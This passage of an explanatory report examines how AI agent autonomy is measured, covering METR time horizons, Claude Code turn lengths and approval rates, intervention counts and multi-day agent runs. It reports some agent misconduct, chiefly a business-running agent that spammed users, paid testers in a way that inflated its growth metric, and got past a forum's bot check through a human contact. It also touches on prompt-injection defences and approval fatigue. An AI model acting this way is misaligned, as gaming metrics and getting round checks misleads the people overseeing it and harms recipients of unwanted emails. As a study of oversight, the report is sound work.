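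In the last row, the agent doesn't reach 99% at any task length. METR found that the logistic and Weibull curves predicted results on unseen tasks about equally well, so its data give little reason to choose between 14 and 29 seconds. The title of an October 2026 preprint by Pranay Mahendrakar makes the general point that the 50% trend "barely depends on which is right, and every high-reliability forecast does".

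METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It estimates that measuring them would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, and the 3/n rule gives the same number for a failure rate of 1%. The tasks would also have to be almost flawless. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

METR expects the horizon at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the other two. Even if it does, users can't work out from that rate how long a task is safe to delegate today. If an agent's 99% horizon is half a minute and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach an hour in about two years.

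### A few tasks with a lot of influence

The most common complaint about METR's figures is that they depend on very few tasks. A commenter on LessWrong's *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* counted only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long, the range where most of 2025's progress had happened, and suggested that training on cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning code would raise a model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* similarly argues that a few lucky or overfitted successes on the longest tasks could have a large effect on the figures.

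METR's own checks support this concern. About 15% of its tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a collection of AI research problems. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thought the model was probably just good at that type of problem.

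METR doesn't dispute that the figures are imprecise. One of the paper's main authors wrote of Opus 4.5, "I really have no idea" whether its true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The author argued that the paper set out to measure a trend over six years, during which horizons grew more than a thousandfold. If one model's horizon is wrong by a factor of two, a date on the trend shifts by only one doubling time, which is 3.6 months at the current rate. This is a good argument for trusting the trend, but it doesn't help someone decide whether one new model is better than another.

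A different set of tasks can also give a very different horizon. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the method to a collection of unusual machine-learning problems and got 38 hours for Opus 4.6, about three times METR's figure, and 14.5 hours for GPT-5, about four times METR's figure. The horizon doubled about every five months. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. An agent with a two-hour horizon for software might therefore manage only those on-screen tasks that take people one to three minutes.

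### How long the work takes people

Estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. METR estimates that about 80% of individual attempts take a time within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that about 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four. A task that an expert estimated at 8 hours could easily take 2 hours or 32 hours.

People have finished very few of the long tasks. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks it lists at eight hours or more, and the rest are estimates. The eight-hour limit on attempts is probably one reason. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November 2026 set are estimates.

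One known problem inflates the time horizons, and another lowers them. The inflation comes from noisy task times, because the tasks rated longest tend to be those whose lengths METR has overestimated. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR was very unsure of the size of the effect.

METR also leaves out people's failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. Suppose one person finishes in 2 hours and another is still stuck after 8. The second person would need more than 8 hours, but METR records the task as taking 2. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed attempts would raise agents' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR excludes them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

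Neither problem changes the doubling time much. If every human time were recorded as twice its true length, every horizon would also double, and the growth factor from one model to the next would stay the same. ErnestScribbler's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even when the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3.

The exception would be an error that grew with task length. Tom Cunningham of METR pointed out that if the estimates for long tasks are systematically wrong, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggested that better-qualified people may have attempted the harder tasks and finished them faster than the others would have, and asked METR for the data to check.

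### Minutes that are not equally hard

Even if the times people take were measured perfectly, they would be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, estimating the relationship from the data instead. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose roughly as METR assumes outside that range. Their method also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's.

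Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so the models that followed it could have gained several doublings from a fairly small improvement. A doubling in 2024 may not represent the same progress as one in 2026, though Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

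This problem mostly affects the 50% horizons of older models, because those of the newest models are far above 30 minutes. Newer models are affected at higher reliability levels. For example, GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is in the flat region, where a 10-minute task and a 25-minute task are about equally hard for AI, so a small change in its success rate could move that horizon by many minutes.

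METR wrote in March 2026 that human time was "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for models. It has kept using human time because people can understand it. An agent's score on an abstract scale of ability might have better statistical properties, but few readers would know what a rise from 1.2 to 1.5 meant.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite right answer, and they include everything needed to do them. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a contractor, since an employee who knows the project could often do the same work much faster. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the overall quality of their work instead of using an automatic score.

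Automatically scored tasks can also overestimate real-world performance, because AI developers train models on the same kind of task, giving them problems that a program can check and reinforcing whatever works. A METR author conceded that avoiding any overestimate would mean building more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, "which is hard".

Internal records from two companies indicate roughly how large the overestimate is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success on work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's chart. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google.

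These ratios overstate the case against METR, because METR did not measure the longer horizons. Ramez Naam inferred them from the models' scores on a different index of AI ability. The 80% threshold also exaggerates the difference if some of the employees' tasks were impossible as described. Under the constant-hazard model, the 80% horizon would fall by 73% if 15% of tasks were impossible, and by 94% if 19% were. A 33-fold gap could therefore come partly from bad instructions, missing files or unsolvable problems.

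The benchmark figure is still unreliable for a manager, who has to deal with those tasks too. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on work from its employees than on METR's original tasks. METR's new judgment tasks address part of this problem, but they need people to grade the results.

### Elapsed time, help and failures

METR doesn't publish how long agents work on its tasks, because that depends heavily on the provider and on how METR sets up the agent. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, it finishes a task that takes a person 12 hours in 3 hours, and a user who mistook the time horizon for running time would leave it idle for the other 9.

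Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had worked on software continuously for 30 hours, although METR originally estimated its time horizon at about two hours. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* found the claim dubious and pointed out that anyone could make an older model work for 30 hours by slowing it down. Both figures could be right, since an agent can spend 30 hours on work that includes many short pieces, or on a long task that it would usually fail.

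METR's tests also exclude the help agents get in ordinary use, such as having someone answer their questions or correct them partway through, so the results don't show how many interventions a longer project would need. An agent with a two-hour horizon might contribute to a month-long project if a programmer checked its work every hour. METR says it has no tasks that involve back-and-forth with a person, so it cannot say how much supervision to assume for a horizon of several years.

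A longer horizon may not proportionally reduce the time people spend supervising an agent. METR expects better agents to fail in more complicated ways, which take longer to sort out. If an agent needs ten corrections a day at 3 minutes each, its user spends 30 minutes on them. If a new version needs only five corrections but each takes 10 minutes, the total rises to 50 minutes.

An agent's 80% time horizon doesn't include the time a person spends checking its work, which can take longer than redoing its failures. If a task would take a person an hour and the agent gets it right 80% of the time, checking each result for 10 minutes and redoing the failures takes the person an average of 22 minutes per task. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 62 minutes, and the person would be faster without the agent.

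The time horizon also does not reflect what happens when an agent fails. One agent might leave a bug unfixed and another might delete a customer database while trying to fix it, and both would fail the task. If the second agent also fixed the bug, it would pass if the scoring program tested only for the bug.

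## Agents in use: user roles, approvals and turn duration, 2023 to 2026

METR tests agents without human help. In ordinary use, someone is usually there to approve commands, answer questions and stop the agent when it goes wrong. Researchers have proposed new levels of autonomy to describe what that person does, and in 2026 developers began publishing data on how often people step in and how long agents work between instructions.

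In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded AI systems by the role of the AI, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Feng and colleagues graded agents by the role of the user instead:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
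| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and works |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

A hypothetical agent with the same model, tools and computer at every level illustrates the differences. A user asks it for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 2, the agent tells the user that it can't open a paywalled article, and the user decides to skip it. At level 4, it requests passwords for the sites it plans to use and ignores anything else it can't open. At level 5, it works around every obstacle and delivers a finished report.

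Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one do a simple job alone. The developer decides how much freedom an agent has, but how long a user can sensibly leave it alone still depends on its ability, since a weak agent at level 5 will fail unattended.

The proposed test, an "assisted evaluation", makes an agent's level depend on its capability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores below a chosen threshold, the testers repeat the tasks with more and more help, starting with approvals, and the amount of help it needs to pass determines its level. With a threshold of 80%, an agent that scores 60% alone and 85% with a user approving its actions is at level 4. If the developer swaps in a better model that scores 85% alone, the agent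 moves up to level 5, even if its instructions about when to consult the user haven't changed. The test measures how much help the agent needs, while the definition of the levels concerns how much user involvement the developer intended. Johnson and colleagues distinguished these two properties in 2011, calling them self-sufficiency and self-directedness.

Like the levels for cars, Feng and colleagues' levels for agents leave out how often the system needs a person and how much harm it could do. They point out that an agent that needs one click of approval before doing something dangerous may be about as risky as one that needs none. Their definitions also allow the user to be another AI, so a level 4 agent might have no person involved.

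### Grading an agent from its code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to grade agents by reading their orchestration code, without running them. This code connects a model to its tools and controls when the model stops. Their examples all used AutoGen, a free framework for building agents.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
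| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Any code the agent writes |
| Environment | Isolated, with limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Isolated from the computer it runs on | Full access to the computer and the internet |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on the number of rounds | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Consults the user at every step | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
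| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for the user | Logs | No logs |

Much of the grading consists of looking up settings. For example, AutoGen's human input setting can be "always", "terminate" or "never", which correspond to the three grades for keeping a human in the loop.

Three researchers scored ten applications this way. Eight could run any code they wrote, and seven never consulted the user. One, GPT-Academic, got the highest grade for actions, environment and orchestration but consulted its user at every step. Averaging its grades would hide that the user's attention was its main restraint.

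The researchers didn't always agree on the scores. Cihon and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add tools that AutoGen's settings don't cover. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness because what an agent can do largely determines how much damage it can cause.

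Reading an agent's code takes little effort and can reveal a dangerous set-up before anyone runs the agent. Researchers found, for instance, that the application Composio consistently overrode AutoGen's default of running code in an isolated environment.

An agent's settings can't show what happens during a run. Even an agent set to "always" consult its user may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply, much like level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. An agent that consults its user may direct several others that never do. A limit of 20 rounds could stop an agent after about three minutes if each round takes 10 seconds, or after ten hours if each round starts a half-hour program.

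Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses how users and agents interact. In many coding agents, the model chooses when to ask a question and the user can change the approval settings during a task, so two people running identical code could give the agent very different amounts of freedom.

### Timing a turn in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed public study of how people supervise an agent. It mainly covers Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers.

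Anthropic timed each turn from when the agent started working until it finished or asked a question, or the user interrupted it. If a programmer tells the agent to fix a failing test and it reports 45 seconds later that the test passes, the turn lasts 45 seconds. If the agent instead stops after 20 seconds to ask which of two fixes the programmer prefers, that turn lasts 20 seconds, and the programmer's answer starts another.

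The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user with typical turns who gives the agent 40 instructions a day would see a turn that long about once every 25 days.

The 99.9th percentile of turn duration fell to about 42 minutes after mid-January. Anthropic suggested that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work, and that new users had changed the mix of users, whose number doubled between January and mid-February. New users could lower the figure substantially even if existing users kept the same habits. If new users gave as many instructions as existing users but never ran long turns, the 99.9th percentile for everyone would be the 99.8th percentile for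 existing users, which is shorter. According to the AI newsletter Latent Space, turn duration rebounded when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

A programmer might supervise an agent throughout a 45-minute turn by watching the screen. If a request for permission doesn't count as a question, the programmer might also approve dozens of commands during that turn.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

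At the time of the study, Claude Code requested approval for each action by default, but users could tell it to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. A beginner who checks every command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong.

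That is plausible, but the data don't track the same people from their first session to their 750th. The data cover accounts created after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. They may also have attempted harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions regardless of how they supervised the agent.

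Users interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or a correction in 32% of cases, because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had received enough help to carry on alone in 7%. Counting all of these interruptions as failures would overstate how often the agent failed.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons included requesting passwords or access (12%) and getting approval before acting (11%). Anthropic treats these stops as a form of oversight but cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Each stop also ends a turn, so an agent's turns could become shorter as it gets better at recognising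 when it needs help.

Anthropic also had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both are upper estimates, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. These included sending emails to customers, and an agent might send the wrong email in a turn that lasts only a few seconds.

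### What an approval is worth

By August 2026, Anthropic had concluded that many user approvals were not a meaningful check on Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Attentive users would also approve nearly every command if nearly all commands were safe, so the 97% figure doesn't prove that users were inattentive. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse some requests. But a plan can be unsatisfactory in many harmless ways, while a routine command usually gives users little to object to.

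At a 97% approval rate, counting only refusals instead of every answer would make the mean time between interventions about 33 times as long.

By then, 25% of interactive sessions began with all permission requests switched off. On 14 August, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky, so it does most of what the user does in Feng and colleagues' "approver" role. After the change, a rise in the share of sessions without manual approval no longer necessarily means that users trust the agent more, since they may just have kept the default.

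### Later figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and outside

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by counting actions instead of minutes. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100.

If each session had four turns and interruptions were independent, the earlier interruption rates would mean that about 19% of beginners' sessions and 31% of experienced users' sessions had at least one interruption.

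People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. So one grade can't describe a session well, as the four-function scale of 2000 also showed. The agent took about eight actions per turn when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions.

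Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measured turn durations using spring 2026 Claude Code data from customers of Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking programmers' work. The median turn was 1 minute, the 99th percentile 27 minutes and the 99.9th percentile 94 minutes. Jellyfish's rounding makes 1 minute the shortest possible turn, so its median is compatible with Anthropic's 45 seconds. Its 94 minutes is about twice Anthropic's January figure, but the users and the method of timing differ, so the gap may not mean that turns got longer.

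Jellyfish also reports low supervision, meaning that people were active for 30% or less of the time, in 83% of the longest turns and 9% of ordinary ones. Much of this difference comes from turn length, since somebody who types for two minutes is active for 67% of a 3-minute turn but only 2% of a 100-minute one. Under this definition, a programmer who watches the whole turn without typing also provides low supervision.

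Its claim that long-running agents are more productive is also doubtful. The longest turns produced an average of 0.40 commits (saved changes to the code), compared with 0.02 for ordinary turns. But the longest turns lasted at least 94 minutes each, so a commit took about 235 minutes of running time or more. If ordinary turns averaged two minutes, a commit took them about 100 minutes.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and academic researchers, adds up how long each person's agents ran in a day on Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code. Among OpenAI employees using Codex on 11 June 2026, the median was 2.5 hours and the 99th percentile was about 71 hours. A total of 71 hours could come from three agents running day and night or nine running for about eight hours each.

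Most people outside OpenAI ran one agent at a time. In the week before 11 June, 64% of individual users and 67% of users in organisations never had two running at once, while about 29% of OpenAI's own users had five or more at some point. Fan-out was meant to measure how many robots one person could look after, but these figures count only how many agents were running, and someone who starts five may not be able to look after them all.

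By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. This ratio can rise because people start more agents, even if no agent runs longer without help.

### Why a longer turn can mean almost anything

Suppose an agent spends 20 minutes writing code and another 20 waiting for tests to run. Several changes would alter the length of the turn without altering the work:

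| Change | Turn duration |
|---|---|
| None | 40 minutes |
| The model writes 2.5 times as fast | 28 minutes |
| Two subagents split the writing equally | 30 minutes |
| The agent asks one question halfway through | Two turns of 20 minutes |
| The test server stalls for an hour | 100 minutes |

The faster model is a realistic case because Anthropic had just released a mode for Opus 4.6 that produced output 2.5 times as fast. Subagents, which the main agent starts to do part of the job, can together do hours of work during a short turn, and a person reviewing the result has to check all of it.

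Waiting can make up most of a long run. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) gives timings for agents that built 11 features for a phone app overnight. The run took 14.6 hours, but the model was working for only 26% of that time, or about 3.8 hours. After some changes to the set-up, the next run produced twice as many features. Without any waiting, the first run would have been almost three quarters shorter, and the agents would have seemed much less autonomous if judged by running time.

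In that run, one Claude Code session acted as manager, approving plans and merging finished features. This let the work continue without a person, but a log of only human actions would omit those approvals.

Jellyfish Research found similar waiting in a small sample of the longest turns. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another just checked something every ten minutes and produced no output.

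Researchers who try to exclude idle time have to decide what counts as idle. Johnston and colleagues count gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses as running time and exclude longer ones, which often occur when an agent is paused or waiting for its user. If an agent works for one minute and then waits for a test, three times over, this method records 78 minutes of running time when each test takes 25 minutes, but only 3 minutes when each takes 35. It also counts a 20-minute wait for the user's answer as running time.

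### Could users leave agents alone for longer?

Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it called a "deployment overhang". It contrasted Claude Code's longest turns, which lasted about 42 minutes, with METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic says that these figures are "not directly comparable", because METR's is the time a person would take. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would do five hours of human work in about 43 minutes, which would leave almost no gap between the two figures. A user who wants better than even odds of success also has good reason to choose smaller tasks or check the work sooner.

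The 45-second median doesn't show an overhang either. Someone who wants one line of code changed gains nothing from a longer turn.

Anthropic also notes that the longest turns lengthened steadily, whereas it would expect sharp jumps when new models came out if better models were the only cause. This suggests that users were gradually making more use of abilities the models already had, though improvements to Claude Code or a change in its users could produce the same trend. Later data from Jellyfish Research look less smooth, with the longest turns on Opus 4.7 rising above 150 minutes soon after people began using it, then settling near 90.

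Anthropic's internal data are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This doesn't show that employees could have intervened even less, because the remaining interventions may have kept the sessions on track. Employees may also have learned to write better instructions, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

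OpenAI's figures from its own research teams are more direct evidence of what agents can do alone. OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours with no human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By these estimates, agents were becoming able to work with less help, but in October they still could not complete most tasks of either length alone.

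An overhang probably exists for some tasks, such as those where a user approves a long series of harmless commands. To measure it, researchers would need experiments like the neglect-time ones, in which software kept people away from a robot for a set time. In a test environment where mistakes do no harm, they could randomly delay some users' interventions and check whether the results got worse.

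### Counting interventions per task

A different approach is to ignore the clock and count how many times an agent needs a person to finish a job. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, proposed two such measures:

- **Human-in-the-loop load** is the total number of interventions in the tasks that an agent completes. Dividing it by the number of completed tasks gives an average.
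- **TCR@k**, or task completion rate at k, is the share of all attempted tasks that an agent completes with no more than k interventions each.

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 8 | 6 |
| Interventions in each completed task | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Human-in-the-loop load | 12 | 1 |
| Average per completed task | 1.5 | 0.17 |
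| TCR@0 | 40% | 50% |
| TCR@1 | 60% | 60% |
| TCR@2 | 70% | 60% |
| Completion rate with no limit | 80% | 60% |

Agent B is better for someone who can't be reached, and Agent A is better for someone willing to answer a couple of requests per task. The load alone would make Agent B look better for both. An agent can also lower its load by giving up. If Agent A had failed the task that needed eight interventions, its load would have dropped from 12 to 4. TCR@k avoids this problem because a failed task never raises the score.

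Neither measure counts the help that people give on tasks that fail. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because they expected a user to notice that the agent was making no progress and stop it. But if Agent A's two failures each took five interventions before the user gave up, the user would have intervened 22 times rather than 12.

Kolluri and colleagues developed the measures to study prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions to an agent in an email or web page that it will read. A common defence is to require approval for every consequential action. They compared this with software that tracks where information came from and requires approval only when an action might break a security rule, for example because untrusted text could have influenced it. With OpenAI's o3-mini model on a standard set of tasks, the simplest version of this software reduced the load from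 48.2 to 32.4 without lowering the completion rate. Their own design, which also told the agent about the security rules so it could plan around them, completed 59.1% of tasks with no approvals, compared with 24.3% for the agent that needed approval for every consequential action.

These results support Feng and colleagues' claim that developers can change an agent's autonomy without changing its model. The count also has an advantage over turn duration, since neither a faster model nor a stalled server would affect it.

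Counting interventions treats them all as equal. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten jobs. The user can approve each job separately, which makes ten interventions, or vouch for the whole email at the start, which makes one. The single decision may take longer than any of the ten, because the user has to check the entire email for hidden instructions, and a mistake would let the agent act on all of them.

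No people took part in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would grant it. That assumption may be fair, since Claude Code users approved 97% of requests, but it doesn't show how carefully people would read a request before responding.

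## Agent runs of hours and days, and the harm possible in that time, 2025 to 2026

Only about one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasted as long as 45 minutes in early 2026, but AI companies had already announced runs of a day or more. Anthropic reported a 30-hour run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and two months later OpenAI said that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests. Neither company published a full record of those runs, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts came before them or how much people helped.

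Some later accounts give more detail. These three runs all took place in 2026:

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Asana's code migration | A small business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 11 days | Two calendar weeks | 24 hours |
| Agents | Dozens | Up to four at a time | One |
| Human checks | Occasional comments on priorities | Progress checks morning and evening, review of every change | Review of the log afterwards |
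| Test of the output | A proof checker, then a full recheck | Automated tests, other code checks and human review | User numbers and revenue |
| Failures disclosed | Several earlier attempts | More elaborate set-ups, which mostly did worse | No revenue, spam, a three-hour freeze |

The shortest run had the worst results.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language with a checker that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. The Lean version was 13 million lines long, according to Anthropic.

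The agents worked on a shared platform that divided the proof into a tree of smaller statements. One agent wrote a statement, and others usually checked that it was true as written. An agent then tried to prove it, assuming the statements below it in the tree, and Lean accepted or rejected the attempt. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem but none of the other mathematics.

In 11 days, the agents proved about 30,300 statements, or nearly two a minute. No mathematician could have kept up, but if Lean accepts the whole tree, a person only needs to confirm that the top statement correctly expresses Fermat's theorem.

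The agents made mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false statement that one reviewing agent approved on the last morning and another caught by working out a counterexample. If nobody had caught it, agents might have wasted hours trying to prove it, but Lean would not have accepted a proof.

The platform had tested each proof separately, so the work still needed checking as a whole after the theorem was marked "proved". In principle, two statements could each rely on the other, and both would pass without either being proved. The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 statements in the final proof, and the day after that it built them as a single project. It then ran two outside checking tools, one of them an independent rewrite of Lean's core.

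A second checker is useful because checkers can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in which Lean's two ways of running code gave different results for the same piece of text. With the resulting contradiction, Lean would accept a proof of any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. The bug doesn't undermine the agents' proof, because a proof that uses the faulty method needs an extra axiom, and theirs uses only Lean's three standard ones.

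Lean checks whether a proof is valid but not whether it is easy to work with, and the agents wrote proofs that passed the check while largely ignoring other standards. By Claude's own later assessment, about two in five of the statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. When the team updated Lean and its main library, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair.

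The 11-day figure also excludes failed attempts, in which the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Some of what they wrote in those attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate. Anthropic similarly disclosed that Claude found a new result on the Riemann zeta function after coordinating about 60 subagents for a day and a half, but had first tried 650 ideas that didn't work.

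Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true and had a detailed proof to follow. Few jobs that a company might leave to agents for 11 days come with a known answer or a detailed guide to reaching it.

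### Two weeks on Asana's tests

Asana, which makes software for managing work, wanted to rewrite its website's interface tests to replace Enzyme, an outdated testing library, with a newer one. Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) says the company used a five-sentence prompt to run up to four Codex agents day and night, each on a different part of the code. Automated checks could catch many mistakes immediately. The most common reason engineers had to intervene was that these checks were slow or unreliable, including one that occasionally took more than ten minutes.

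Converting Asana's test files cost about $12,000, compared with an estimate of $6 million and five years to do it by hand. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, found that the five-year estimate was based on engineers doing the work in spare moments as a low-priority job. The company had already converted about a quarter of its 4,000 or more test files.

That left about 3,000 files. According to OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026), an engineer reviewed every proposed change, and the whole project took a week and a half of engineering time. If that means 60 working hours, the engineer could spend at most 72 seconds reviewing each file. This is enough time to spot a file that looks odd, but not to check carefully that each new test still does what the old one did.

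The automated checks had a particular weakness here because the agents were rewriting the tests. If an old test clicked a button and confirmed that a counter went up, a new test that only clicked the button would also pass, and would keep passing if the counter broke. Asana reports that its test coverage improved, but coverage usually measures how much of the code runs during the tests, not whether the tests would detect a fault. A better check would be to break the website deliberately in a few hundred places and see whether the new tests fail as often as the old ones.

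Even imperfect tests make it easier to see what an agent hasn't finished. When Airbnb did a similar migration of 3,500 files, its software converted 75% of them in four hours and reached 97% after another four days of repeated attempts, according to Gergely. Engineers then finished the rest in a week, using drafts from the model. Without tests, Airbnb would have had no quick way to find the quarter of the files that didn't work after the first four hours.

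### Why a checker makes long runs possible

Mistakes accumulate over a long job unless something corrects them. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If a checker catches 99.9% of the mistakes and the agent redoes those steps, the chance of finishing with no mistakes left rises to about 99%, and the job takes about ten extra steps.

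The improvement comes from the checker, since the agent is no better at any single step. A long run is therefore impressive only if something was rejecting bad work throughout. An agent that runs for 30 hours without a checker may have made a mistake in the first hour and built on it for the other 29.

Some software teams now spend much of their time making agents reliable. OpenAI describes engineers who wrote none of the code for a million-line product themselves and worked instead on the agents' tools and feedback. Teams can also have a second agent watch the first. In an OpenAI demonstration, a "watchdog" agent kept a rewrite of a programming tool in line with its requirements. A watchdog is more flexible than a test but less dependable, because a second copy of a model may misunderstand the requirements in the same way as the first.

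### A day running a business

*We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, by Bottleneck Labs, describes an agent that ran a business with no checker reviewing its actions before they took effect. The company gave the agent $350, a computer, an email address and a working iPhone app with 61 users, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and no new revenue. The headline reports a loss of $447, but the listed balances fell by only $99.50.

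The agent made some sensible changes to the code, then spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise, but websites kept blocking it as a bot. It sent unwanted emails to people who had tried the app, and in the last 12 hours it changed the price six times. It also set up a $99.50 campaign to pay 50 testers to use the app, with an incentive to buy it. Paid testers would inflate the number of users, which was supposed to show whether the business was growing.

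Someone other than the experimenters did help the agent. The agent emailed the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, who agreed to post about the app after the forum's security check had blocked the agent. A log of Bottleneck Labs' interventions would not include this help.

The agent did nothing for three of the 24 hours because the web browser had used up the computer's memory, which froze the machine until it restarted.

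In the Fermat and Asana projects, bad work could sit in a file until a checker or an engineer rejected it. The business agent's emails reached people as soon as it sent them, so a later test could have shown that the emails were a mistake but couldn't have recalled them.

### Counting the actions that nobody can undo

To estimate how much harm is possible, hours are less useful than the number of irreversible actions that agents take before someone stops them:

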